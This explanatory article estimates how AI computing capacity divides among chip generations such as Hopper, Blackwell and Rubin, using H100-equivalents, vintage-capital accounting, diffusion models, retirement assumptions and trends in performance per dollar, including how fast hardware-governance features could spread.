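# How AI computing capacity divides among chip generations, and how to project it

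## Chip generations and what counts as installed capacity

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialised for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. A chip generation is a family of accelerators built on one design. The recent generations from Nvidia, the largest seller, are Ampere, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin, from oldest to newest. Data centres contain accelerators of different ages and designs because their owners keep buying new chips while the old ones still run. A generation's share is the fraction of all installed computing capacity that its chips provide. Outsiders have to estimate these shares because chip companies do not consistently disclose what they sell. Much of the public evidence comes from *AI Chip Sales*, a database in which the research organisation Epoch AI estimates sales from earnings reports, company statements and press coverage.

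Each generation's share of capacity matters for several practical questions. In late 2025 the US government was deciding whether to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a Hopper chip. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, put installed Hopper capacity at just over half of Blackwell's that December, so a rule on Hopper chips still affected a large amount of computing. The shares also help show how soon a feature found only in new chips will be common. For example, an operator can split Nvidia's A100, an Ampere chip, into as many as seven independent instances, but such a hardware feature spreads only as fast as owners install chips that have it. The mix also affects electricity use: the B200, a Blackwell chip, does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Investors and lenders care about how fast old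 chips lose value, but Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and now also its interim chief executive, said in November 2026 that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate, as Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports.

### What a chip is, and whose chips count

An accelerator does the same multiplications and additions on thousands of numbers at once, while an ordinary processor handles varied instructions a few at a time. Nvidia's accelerators are still called GPUs because they descend from graphics chips. The H100, the main chip in Nvidia's Hopper generation, was released at $34,000 in 2022. A single accelerator now draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven.

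AI chips are sold as packages, each of which joins one or more pieces of silicon, called dies, to a stack of fast memory. Server makers mount the packages in machines, eight to a typical H100 server and 72 to the racks in which most Blackwell chips ship. Counts of chips can mix up these units. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put shipments through October 2025 at 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs, excluding China. Epoch AI points out that Huang counted dies for Blackwell, and each Blackwell package holds two, so the figure comparable to Hopper's 4 million is 3 million.

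Nvidia's chips are also only part of the fleet. Google designs its own accelerators, called Tensor Processing Units or TPUs, and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. Amazon has the Trainium line, AMD the Instinct line and Huawei the Ascend line, each with its own generations and release schedule. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of these chips except Huawei's, which come from a separate supply chain. By late 2025 Nvidia accounted for about half of the chips that these five designers had sold and over 66% of the computing capacity. A figure for "Hopper's share" therefore needs to specify whether it is a share of Nvidia's capacity or of all five designers' capacity. A generation that makes up 60% of Nvidia's capacity would make up only about 40% of the five designers' total.

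### Nvidia's generations and their dates

Nvidia's data-centre generations first shipped in volume on these dates:

| Generation | Main chip | First volume shipment |
|---|---|---|
| Volta | V100 | Quarter to July 2017 |
| Ampere | A100 | May 2020 |
| Hopper | H100 | Quarter to October 2022 |
| Blackwell | B200 | Quarter to January 2025 |
| Blackwell Ultra | B300 | Quarter to July 2025 |
| Rubin | Rubin GPU | Quarter to October 2026 |

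Blackwell Ultra is a mid-cycle upgrade within the Blackwell generation, but it has its own row because Nvidia and its analysts often report it separately.

Choosing the dates takes some judgement because a launch stretches over months. Nvidia sent customers its first Rubin samples in February 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers*, 2026), but samples add almost nothing to the world's capacity. The first production shipments, worth nearly $20 billion, came in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

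Volta and Ampere are easy to date. Nvidia (2017) reported shipping Volta "in volume" in the quarter to 30 July 2017, and Nvidia (2020) announced on 14 May 2020 that the A100 was in full production and shipping to customers. Hopper is harder to date because shipments began in the quarter to 30 October 2022 (Nvidia, 2022), but volumes stayed low that year. A stricter date might be January 2023, by which time the H100 was bringing in much more revenue than the A100. Blackwell started faster, with billions of dollars in sales in its first quarter, which ended on 26 January 2025 (Nvidia, 2025).

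The Blackwell Ultra row is the doubtful one. Mid-2025 is a safe date, but the exact quarter is less certain. Otto (2025) reports tens of billions of dollars in revenue from Blackwell Ultra in the quarter to July 2025. But Constellation Research's *Nvidia delivers strong Q2, rides data center demand* quotes Kress telling investors that factories switched over to it in late July and early August. The two statements are unlikely to both be exact.

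The gap between full generations has narrowed from nearly three years (Volta to Ampere) to 21 months (Blackwell to Rubin). If chips last as long as they used to, more generations are now in service at the same time.

### Generation and vintage

A chip's generation depends on its design, while its vintage is the period in which it was sold. For example, Nvidia (2023) announced the H200 as a Hopper chip with larger and faster memory, and expected systems containing it to ship from the second quarter of 2024. An H200 sold in 2025 therefore has an old design but a recent vintage. The design determines its peak speed and features, and the vintage determines its age and so how many years of work it probably has left.

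Old chip generations keep selling for longer than their launch dates suggest. Nvidia still took about $2 billion from Hopper in the quarter to October 2025, the platform's thirteenth quarter according to Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). That count puts Hopper's first quarter as the one that ended in October 2022, which supports the date in the table. Sales of an old generation can even rise. In the quarter to July 2026, Hopper shipments to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia projects $432 billion annual revenue run rate on Q2 surge*. They reached $2.4 billion in the next quarter, when Rubin arrived, according to Observer. That was still only about 2% of the quarter's data-centre revenue, so a model that ends each generation's sales when its successor ships would have been only slightly wrong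 here.

Chips within a generation also differ in computing power. Hopper includes the H20, which Nvidia made for China and which has far less computing power than the H100 to comply with US export rules. Careful estimates therefore convert each model to computing capacity separately before adding up the generation, though the data do not always allow it. Nvidia never reported H200 sales separately from H100 sales, so Epoch AI treats the two as one product. This introduces little error because they differ mainly in memory.

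### Produced, sold, delivered, installed, running

A newspaper figure for "the number of AI chips" can refer to chips at any of five stages. A chip counts as produced when the factory finishes it, sold when a customer buys it, delivered when it reaches that customer, installed when it is in place in a data centre, and running when it has power and is doing work.

Production and sales differ by the chips the maker still holds. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, reports units produced and units sold separately in its annual report for 2025. Nvidia does not report these totals. Nvidia (2025) lists inventories of $10.1 billion at the end of January 2025, nearly double the year before, but does not give the share that was finished chips.

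"Sold" is the most ambiguous of the five words, because people also use it for orders. In November 2025 Kress spoke of having "visibility to $500 billion in Blackwell and Rubin revenue", according to VectorShift's transcript. That sum included Rubin chips, which Nvidia had not yet sent out even as samples. Revenue already recorded is firmer evidence, but many of Nvidia's chips go first to companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which assemble them into servers, so a chip that Nvidia has sold and delivered may not yet have reached a data centre.

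Epoch AI aims to count chips that suppliers have delivered and that are ready to install, whether or not they are online yet. The time they then take to come online varies. Large cloud companies took about a month to bring their first Rubin systems into production, half the time they needed for the previous platform, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Where the grid cannot supply enough power, chips can sit in a warehouse for much longer.

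A chip can be running without being fully used. Kress said in November 2025 that customers were fully using their installed Blackwell, Hopper and Ampere chips. This is useful evidence, but a chip seller has an incentive to tell investors so. The company that uses a chip is also often not the one that owns it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates the computing that leading AI developers use separately from what they own.

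### Yearly shipments and accumulated capacity

Shipments are the chips, or the computing capacity, delivered in a given quarter or year. Installed capacity is the total peak computing rate of all the chips in data centres on a given date. A new generation makes up most of shipments well before it makes up most of installed capacity.

Whether Blackwell had overtaken Hopper in 2025 depends on the measure. Blackwell brought in nearly 70% of Nvidia's data-centre computing revenue in the quarter to April. By October, however, Nvidia had shipped a total of 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. Each Blackwell chip is much faster, and the Institute for Progress estimated that Blackwell was well ahead in total computing capacity by December.

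Direct counts of installed chips are scarce, so estimates commonly use cumulative sales instead. This overstates the total because sales include chips still waiting for a building or a power connection, most of which are new, and chips that owners have already scrapped or switched off, most of which are old. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, reasoning that capacity has grown so fast that the oldest chips hardly affect the total.

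A third error instead understates installed capacity. Epoch AI's series begins in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers, so it omits Volta chips from 2017 to 2021 and the A100s that Nvidia sold in the chip's first year and a half. The omission is minor for the world total, because the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if no chip ever wore out. It matters more when estimating Ampere's share.

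### FLOP/s and the H100-equivalent

Adding up capacity across chip designs requires a common unit, usually FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. A FLOP/s figure means little without its number format. Chips can do arithmetic on numbers stored in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and halving the number of bits roughly doubles the rate. A manufacturer that compares a new chip's 4-bit rate with an old chip's 8-bit rate therefore roughly doubles the apparent improvement.

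Epoch AI fixes the format at 8 bits, which AI companies now widely use both to run models and to train them, and expresses the result in H100-equivalents, or H100e. One H100e is the peak 8-bit rate of one Nvidia H100. For any model of chip:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit rate of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit rate of an H100)

The rates are for "dense" arithmetic and exclude the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros. The operations can be either floating-point or integer. Google's TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPU v7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

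A generation's share of capacity is the total H100e of its chips divided by the H100e of the whole fleet. In a fleet of one million H100s and one million TPU v7s, the TPUs are half of the chips but 2.3 ÷ 3.3, or about 70%, of the capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an estimate that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the quarter before, and that the capacity of those shipments doubled to 2 million H100e. Capacity grew faster than the number of chips because the average chip had become more powerful, at about 2.5 H100e.

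The choice of 8 bits is a fairly minor weakness, because most chips speed up in similar proportion as the format shrinks. The more serious weakness is that H100e is based on the peak rate on a specification sheet. Actual performance also depends on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory and exchange it with other chips, and new generations have improved in both respects. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that takes memory and communication into account, and found that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Measured that way, the newest chips would hold a larger share of the world's capacity than they do in H100e.

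## How growth and retirement determine each generation's share

While the market grows quickly, an old generation's share of capacity falls mainly because owners keep adding far larger amounts of new capacity. Retirement of old chips through wear or scrapping has little effect on that share until growth slows, when it matters much more.

### The accounting identity

Installed capacity at date T is a sum over vintages:

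C(T) = Σ N(v) × P(v) × S(T − v)

Here N(v) is the number of chips sold in period v, P(v) is the average performance of those chips in H100e, and S(T − v) is the fraction of them still in service at age T − v. A generation's share is the part of the sum that comes from its chips, divided by C(T). For years when Nvidia sold both Hopper and Blackwell, the sum must have a separate term for each.

Suppose owners bought a million chips two years ago, each with a capacity of 1 H100e, and a million chips this year, each with a capacity of 2.5 H100e. If 90% of the older chips still run, the fleet's capacity is 0.9 + 2.5 = 3.4 million H100e. The older chips are 47% of the chips in service but only 26% of the capacity.

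National statisticians use almost the same sum, called the perpetual inventory method, to estimate a country's stock of machines and buildings. The OECD's manual *Measuring Capital* (2009) works through an example with 16 years of investment. It converts each year's spending to year-16 prices and multiplies by the probability that an asset of that age survives. The 900 spent in year 8 becomes 1,054.5, and a survival probability of 84% leaves 886.9. The surviving amounts add up to 11,173.6 out of roughly 16,150 ever invested, so retirement has removed 31%. Investment in this example has no strong upward trend, whereas for AI chips in a boom the share removed by retirement can be as low as 1%.

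The total in that example is a "gross" stock, which counts every surviving asset as if it were new. The OECD cautions that a gross stock indicates productive capacity only if assets keep their full efficiency until they fail. That assumption is reasonable for peak computing rate, which does not decline as a chip ages.

The identity also resembles the vintage capital models of economics. Robert Solow's growth accounting of 1957 treated all capital as alike. In 1960 Solow objected to the assumption that "old and new capital equipment participate equally in technical progress", since many improvements reach production only inside new machines. Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001), in *Accounting for Growth*, write the capital stock in Solow's 1960 model as

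k(t) = ∫ e^(−δs) × q(t − s) × i(t − s) ds

where the integral runs over all ages s from zero upward. Investment is i, the amount of effective equipment that a unit of investment bought at the time is q, and the rate of physical depreciation is δ. For AI chips, i is chip spending and q is price-performance, so their product is the capacity shipped. The term e^(−δs) is one possible form of the survival fraction S. The model suits chips well because an H100 keeps its original peak rate when faster designs arrive.

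This identity implies that the annual growth factor of capacity shipments, G, is the growth factor of spending times the growth factor of price-performance. If spending doubles in a year and a dollar buys 25% more capacity, G is 2 × 1.25 = 2.5.

### Shares by age under steady growth

Suppose that shipments have grown by a factor G every year for a long time and that no chip ever retires. If the past year's shipments were 1 unit, those of the year before were 1/G, those of the year before that 1/G², and so on. Capacity older than a years is the same series with every term smaller by a factor of G^a, so

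fraction of capacity older than a years = G^(−a)

| G | Older than 1 year | Older than 2 years | Older than 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 44% | 30% |
| 2.5 | 40% | 16% | 6.4% |
| 3.3 | 30% | 9.2% | 2.8% |

At G = 2.5, near the pace of recent years, chips less than two years old provide 84% of capacity. This is partly why Epoch AI excludes sales before 2022 from its data.

Epoch AI's count of Nvidia's chips could include a second-hand chip twice if it reappeared in a new data centre. Epoch AI used the same formula to estimate the largest error this could cause. If the average chip stays in its first data centre for three years and total capacity grows 2.3-fold a year, second-hand chips can make up at most about 1/2.3³, or one-twelfth, of the total.

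If no chips are retired, the share of capacity older than a given age equals total capacity that long ago divided by total capacity now, even if growth was uneven. For example, if the fleet grew 2.5-fold in one year and 1.5-fold in the next, it is now 3.75 times as large as it was two years ago, so 27% of its capacity is more than two years old.

### The rise and fall of one generation

If total capacity grows by a factor of G each year, and a generation makes up all shipments for exactly two years before its successor immediately takes over, its share can be calculated in two stages. While it is on sale, all capacity added since its launch belongs to it, so its share after t years is 1 − G^(−t). Once sales end, its capacity stays fixed while the total keeps growing, so its share is (1 − G^(−2)) × G^(−(t − 2)).

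| Years since launch | G = 1.5 | G = 2.5 | G = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 60% | 70% |
| 2 (sales end) | 56% | 84% | 91% |
| 3 | 37% | 34% | 28% |
| 4 | 25% | 13% | 8% |
| 5 | 16% | 5% | 3% |

At G = 2.5, the generation passes half of all capacity about nine months after launch and peaks at 84% when its sales end. Its share drops below half again once the fleet has grown by a further factor of 0.84 ÷ 0.5 = 1.68, which takes ln 1.68 ÷ ln 2.5 = 0.57 years, or about seven months. It therefore holds a majority for a little under two years.

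Faster growth raises a generation's peak share and makes the decline after it steeper. If G is below about 1.41 (the square root of 2), a generation sold for two years never reaches half of capacity.

The time between launches also affects a generation's peak share. At G = 2.5, a generation sold alone for three years would peak at 94%, while one sold alone for 21 months, the latest gap between Nvidia's full generations, would peak at 80%. Longer gaps also help explain why Epoch AI, in data that ended before Blackwell, found that older generations fell below half about four years after their introduction. The formula gives only 2.6 years in the two-year example, but 3.7 years with three years between generations and the 2.3-fold growth that Epoch AI measured.

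### Gradual transitions

In practice, generations overlap. Nvidia was still selling Hopper chips when Rubin arrived. *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution for Successive Generations* (Norton and Bass, 1987), a marketing research paper, provides a widely used description of such transitions. It combines the spread of a new product among buyers with its displacement of an older one.

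Their starting point was an earlier curve by Bass. F(t) is the fraction of eventual buyers who have adopted a product t years after its launch, and it grows at the rate

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The coefficient p measures how readily people buy of their own accord, and q (unrelated to Solow's q) measures the influence of those who have already bought. When q is larger than p, adoption follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off.

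Shi and Chumnumpan, in *Modelling Market Dynamics of Multi-Brand and Multi-Generational Products*, set out the two-generation case. If the second generation launches at time τ, the units of each in use are

U1 = m1 × F1(t) × (1 − F2(t − τ))

U2 = F2(t − τ) × (m2 + m1 × F1(t))

Here m1 is the size of the market that the first generation opened, and m2 is the extra market that the second opens. A fraction F2 of the first generation's customers switches to the second generation. This switching doesn't change the total, which is m1F1 + m2F2.

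The model needs changes to fit AI chips. It assumes fixed market sizes, so the number of units in use eventually levels off, whereas shipments of AI chips have been multiplying. It also assumes that a customer who adopts the new product gives up the old one, but a cloud company that buys Blackwell chips can keep its Hopper chips running. Both problems go away if F2 describes only the new generation's share of current shipments and G sets the total. This is close to the original use, since Norton and Bass tested their model by projecting shipments.

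A generation's share of installed capacity rises while its share of current shipments exceeds its share of the stock, and it peaks when the two are equal. Suppose each handover takes a year, with the old generation's share of shipments falling in a straight line from 100% to zero, and successive handovers have midpoints two years apart. At G = 2.5, the peak is then about 77%, compared with 84% for an abrupt switch, and it comes about three months before the midpoint of the handover. The share still drops below half about seven months after the midpoint. A gradual transition therefore lowers and rounds off the peak but hardly changes when the old generation loses its majority. A one-year handover may be too slow for Nvidia, since Blackwell dominated its computing revenue by the second quarter of sales.

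Later versions of the model address some of its gaps. *A Generalized Norton–Bass Model for Multigeneration Diffusion* (Jiang and Jain, 2012) separates customers who switch from the old generation from those who "leapfrog" it and buy the new one directly. This difference affects chip retirement because a company that skipped Hopper has no Hopper chips to remove when it installs Blackwell. Shi and Chumnumpan add competition between brands, which would matter for shares across all five designers because a Hopper customer might move to Google's TPUs.

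Such additions soon require more data than is available. Shi and Chumnumpan point out that an earlier model needed 16 parameters to describe three kinds of wireless service in Hong Kong, none with more than two generations. AI chips have gone through only a handful of transitions, so the data can probably support nothing more detailed than a straight line or a simple S-curve. Neither shape allows for a small late revival like Hopper's in 2026.

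### Adding retirement

If every chip runs for exactly L years and then stops, the retired capacity is everything older than L. Under steady growth it makes up G^(−L) of all the capacity ever sold:

| G | L = 3 years | L = 5 years | L = 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 46% | 27% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 13% | 6% |
| 2.5 | 6.4% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

At G = 2.5, yearly shipments five years ago were about 1% of today's, so whether those chips still run makes little difference to the total. At G = 1.3, shipments five years ago were more than a quarter of today's.

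Retirement also changes the shares. With a fixed life of L years, the fraction of working capacity older than a years becomes

(G^(−a) − G^(−L)) ÷ (1 − G^(−L))

If chips are retired after five years, the share of capacity in chips more than three years old falls only from 6.4% to 5.4% at G = 2.5. At G = 1.3, it falls from 46% to 25%.

Chips do not all retire at the same age, however. In a boom, this variation increases the fraction of capacity removed, because most of the fleet is young and early retirements affect more chips. When lifetimes vary, the fraction removed is the average of G^(−L) over all chips. Epoch AI assumes lifetimes that follow a bell curve with a mean of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5. At G = 2.5, that removes about 2.6% of cumulative capacity, compared with 1% for a fixed five-year life. Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's total was 3 × 10^21 FLOP/s with a mean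 lifetime of three years and 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s with a mean of nine, while growth stayed at 2.3-fold a year. The formula predicts this stable growth rate, because under steady growth retirement removes the same fraction of the total every year.

A constant risk of retirement at every age has a much larger effect. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that computing capacity is retired at a rate of 0.3 a year. If capacity grows by a factor of G each year, the surviving fraction of cumulative capacity is ln G ÷ (ln G + 0.3), so at G = 2.5 retirement removes about 25%. The share of remaining capacity that is more than two years old falls from 16% to 9%.

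That rate is probably too high for estimating generation shares. *GATE* bases it on the time to failure of chips in Titan, an American supercomputer, and Epoch AI notes that such failures do not always put a chip permanently out of use. But the comparison shows that retirement is negligible in a boom only if few chips leave service young, which a long average life does not guarantee.

A slowdown in shipment growth also takes time to affect retirement. Suppose that shipments grow 2.5-fold a year and then stay flat, with every chip lasting five years. Two years after the slowdown, about 2% of all the capacity ever sold has been retired. The share rises to 9% after four years and 18% after five, because the large purchases from the end of the boom have been retired by then. A forecast that ignores retirement would therefore have a small error at first and a sizeable one a few years later.

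### How long a new feature takes to spread

The same arithmetic gives the time that a feature found only in new chips needs to reach most of the installed capacity. If every chip sold after some date has the feature and nothing retires, its coverage after t years is 1 − G^(−t). Coverage reaches 90% when the fleet has grown tenfold, which takes ln 10 ÷ ln G years. Retirement speeds this up by removing chips that lack the feature:

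| G | Years to 90% coverage, no retirement | Years to 90% coverage, five-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 8.8 | 4.1 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 3.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

G is growth after the feature's launch, so a boom that ended before then does not speed the feature's spread. Without retirement, reaching 99% takes twice as long as reaching 90%, or five years at G = 2.5.

Cars illustrate how slowly a new generation spreads when the total grows little. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) in the United States found that a new safety feature typically takes decades to reach most vehicles on the road. The number of cars grows slowly, so new features spread mainly as new cars replace scrapped ones. Adoption is also slow because carmakers often put new features on only a few luxury models at first.

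A feature also spreads more slowly among chips when only some new ones have it. If 95% of new chips have the feature, 90% coverage takes 3.2 years at G = 2.5, and if fewer than 90% have it, coverage never reaches 90%. If Nvidia kept its late-2025 share, a feature exclusive to its chips would level off at about two-thirds of the five designers' combined capacity.

Proposals to regulate AI through its hardware depend on this calculation. Some would require new chips to support attestation, which lets a chip prove to an outside authority that it follows set rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that such a requirement can work without covering every chip, because the uncovered fraction shrinks as new chips spread. At G = 2.5, it would shrink to a tenth in two and a half years.

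Developing the mechanisms may take longer than deploying them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a timeline of six to eight years or more for the most critical ones, such as metering computation on the chip itself. If the first chips with these mechanisms ship at the end of that period, 90% coverage would come eight and a half to ten and a half years after development starts, or later. A slowdown to G = 1.5 would add about three years if no chips retire, or a little over one year if chips last five years.

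*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that delay enlarges the pool of chips without such mechanisms. At G = 2.5, each year of delay multiplies that pool by 2.5, although its share of capacity still falls to a tenth two and a half years after chips with the mechanisms start shipping. The paper therefore puts a high value on mechanisms that owners can add to existing chips. If owners could add them to half of the existing capacity when the new chips launch, coverage would reach 90% in 1.8 years instead of 2.5.

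An old generation's share can fall while its capacity barely changes. If no chips retire, then when 90% of capacity has a new feature, the other 10% is the entire fleet that existed when the feature launched, still running at its full peak rate. Epoch AI estimates that Ampere's share of Nvidia's capacity fell from 86% in early 2023 to 21% in late 2024, while Ampere's total computing rate fell by only about 2%. Anyone who could use a given number of A100s for a task in 2023 could still do so almost two years later. If chips last exactly five years, the last ones without a new feature retire five years after they stop being sold, however fast the rest of the fleet grows.

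## How much more computing each generation provides

Each new generation of AI chips is faster than the last, but published estimates of the improvement range from 28% to 69% a year. The studies differ mainly in which chips they include and which number format they use. Those choices also affect estimates of each generation's share of computing capacity. The same sales estimates put Blackwell chips at either half or nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity in mid-2026, depending on the measure of performance.

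### Performance per chip

The trend is fastest for Nvidia's own products. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) fitted an exponential curve to the peak rates of 102 data-centre GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. Peak 16-bit performance grew by 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years. When only the best GPU from each year was included, growth was 69% a year.

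Both fits count each GPU model once, so a niche variant weighs as much as the H100. They also include a roughly tenfold jump in 16-bit performance that Nvidia can't repeat. Nvidia achieved it by adding 16-bit units in 2016 and "tensor cores", circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, in 2017. Its earlier GPUs had no 16-bit hardware, so the researchers used their 32-bit rate instead.

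Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, looked instead at the chips inside the largest machines. Their sample was 57 systems that started operating between 2019 and early 2025 and ranked among the world's ten fastest at 16-bit precision when they did. Performance per chip grew by a factor of 1.6 a year (90% confidence interval 1.5 to 1.7). They cite a slower trend for AI chips in general, and they think the difference arises because the leading supercomputers mostly contain leading chips.

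| Sample | Format | Which chips | Growth factor per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit | Best of each year | 1.69 | 1.3 years |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit | All 102 models | 1.62 | 1.4 years |
| 57 leading supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 16-bit | Those the systems used | 1.6 | 1.5 years |
| AI chips of many designers | 16-bit | All | 1.38 | 2.2 years |
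| AI chips of many designers | 32-bit | All | 1.28 | 2.8 years |

Over five years, growth by a factor of 1.62 a year makes a chip 11 times as fast, while growth by a factor of 1.38 makes it 5 times as fast. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that the slower estimates give too much weight to hardware that few people use, and treat tensor cores as a separate category when they should be part of one continuous trend. The first argument is a good one for generation shares, since Nvidia supplies most of the capacity, but their own sample isn't weighted by sales either.

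Performance also rises in uneven steps between generations, which a smooth trend doesn't show. A B200 has about 2.3 times the peak 8-bit rate of an H100 and arrived nine quarters later, a growth factor of 1.44 a year. The B300 followed two quarters after that with no improvement at 8 bits. It is therefore better to use each chip's own rating when estimating present shares, and to use trends only for chips that don't exist yet.

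### Performance per dollar

Many estimates start from what buyers spent, so they need to know how much performance a dollar bought. In August 2026 Epoch AI published a study of this for every quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, 12 in all. It covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter the formula is

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip × units sold) ÷ Σ (price of chip × units sold)

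where the sums run over all the chips on sale. A chip therefore influences the average in proportion to the money that buyers spent on it. "Performance" here is the peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand, so a chip that does twice as many operations at half the width gets the same score.

The average rose from about 0.56 trillion to about 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second per constant 2025 dollar. An exponential fit gives growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI (2026) still reported 49% as its headline figure in November.

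It would be wrong to read that as steady progress, and the quarterly figures make the reason plain.

| Quarter | Blackwell's share of spending | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0% | 0.92 |
| 2024 Q3 | 0% | 1.03 |
| 2024 Q4 | 20% | 1.29 |
| 2025 Q1 | 47% | 1.60 |
| 2025 Q2 | 60% | 1.96 |
| 2025 Q3 | 72% | 2.27 |
| 2025 Q4 | 79% | 2.33 |

Epoch AI gives each chip a single price for its whole sales run, except the H100 and H200, whose price falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Average performance per dollar can therefore change only a little until buyers switch to different chips. From 2023 to mid-2024, buyers spent mostly on Hopper, and the average grew by just 6% a year. Then they moved to the GB200, the version of the B200 that Nvidia sells in 72-chip racks, which offered 1.9 times as much performance per dollar as Hopper did in late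 2024. The average roughly doubled within a year. By the last quarter of 2025, the switch was mostly complete and growth had nearly stopped.

So the 49% comes largely from one change of generation, and the fit may overstate annual growth. From the first quarter to the last, the average grew 2.5-fold in two and three-quarter years, or about 40% a year. The gain also varies between generations. At 2023 prices, the H100 offered only about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar as the A100, because Nvidia charged so much more for it.

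Longer comparisons partly support the headline rate. The GB300, the rack version of the B300, costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and has about 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold in nine years, or 49% a year. Using release prices since 2007 and the 16-bit format, Del Sozzo and colleagues found a rise of 41% a year before adjusting for inflation. Epoch AI's series gives 45% on the same basis.

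Part of the recent gain probably depends on 4-bit arithmetic. The GB200 and GB300 have about the same 8-bit rate, but Epoch AI's figure for computing per dollar is 32% higher for the GB300. If that figure used 8-bit rates, the GB300 would have to cost a quarter less than the GB200, so Epoch AI most likely used the GB300's unusually high 4-bit rate. Without the 4-bit rate, the average for the end of 2025 would be about 18% lower, and growth between the first and last quarters would be about 31% a year.

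Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia's profit margin, but Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay only the cost of production plus their manufacturing partners' smaller margins. Epoch AI uses this lower cost as the price of Google's and Amazon's chips. On the scale in the table, Google's TPU v6e then scores 5.9 and Amazon's Trainium2 scores 4.4, against 2.3 for Nvidia's GB300. An outside buyer would probably have to pay more, which would lower both chips' scores.

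This makes the all-chip average misleading for anyone converting one company's revenue into capacity. In the second quarter of 2025, the TPU v6e accounted for about 6% of spending but 19% of the performance sold, so applying the average to Nvidia's revenue would overstate Nvidia's capacity. Google's share of capacity is not inflated, since it depends on units and ratings.

### Peak ratings at 16, 8 and 4 bits

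The table below gives peak rates in trillions of operations per second. The H100's rates come from *Chip Specifications* by SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, and the two Blackwell chips' 4-bit rates come from its *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. Rubin's 4-bit rate comes from Nvidia. An asterisk marks a rate inferred from the rate in another format.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
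| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | No 4-bit hardware |
| B200 | 2,250* | 4,500* | 9,000 |
| B300 | 2,250* | 4,500 | 13,500 |
| Rubin | – | 16,000–25,000* | 50,000 |

The B200's inferred figures assume that the rate doubles when the bit width halves, as it usually does. The B300 is an exception, as Del Sozzo and colleagues put its 4-bit rate at about 3.1 times its 8-bit rate. Rubin's 8-bit range covers both a ratio of 2 and a ratio of 3.1. Extending that estimate to 16 bits would make it too imprecise to be useful.

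Measuring capacity at 8 bits instead of 16 does not change the shares of the H100, B200 and B300, but measuring it at 4 bits changes them substantially. In a fleet with equal numbers of the three chips, the H100s provide 18% of capacity at 16 or 8 bits, and the B300s provide 41%. At 4 bits, the H100s' share falls to 8%, even assuming they run 4-bit work at their 8-bit rate, and the B300s' share rises to 55%.

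The same adjustment can be applied roughly to the real fleet, in which Blackwell held about half of peak 8-bit capacity in mid-2026. If 4-bit arithmetic doubled the rate of every Blackwell chip and left all other chips unchanged, Blackwell's share would rise to 67%. If it tripled the rate, as it does for the B300, the share would be 75%. The true share would be somewhat lower, because some of AMD's chips also run faster at low precision.

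Whether the 4-bit rate deserves that much weight depends on how much work AI companies can do at 4-bit precision without losing accuracy. Some evidence suggests that the B300's advantage is real. In MLPerf, an industry benchmark, GB300 racks ran the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 up to 1.4 times as fast as GB200 racks, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Blackwell Ultra sets reasoning records in MLPerf debut*. That is close to the 1.5-fold difference in their 4-bit rates, though the GB300's larger memory may have contributed to the speedup.

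The same uncertainty affects estimates of export policy's effects. The Institute for Progress estimated that unrestricted H200 exports would shrink the American lead over China in computing to between 6.7-fold and 1.2-fold, depending on Chinese demand and the adoption of 4-bit formats.

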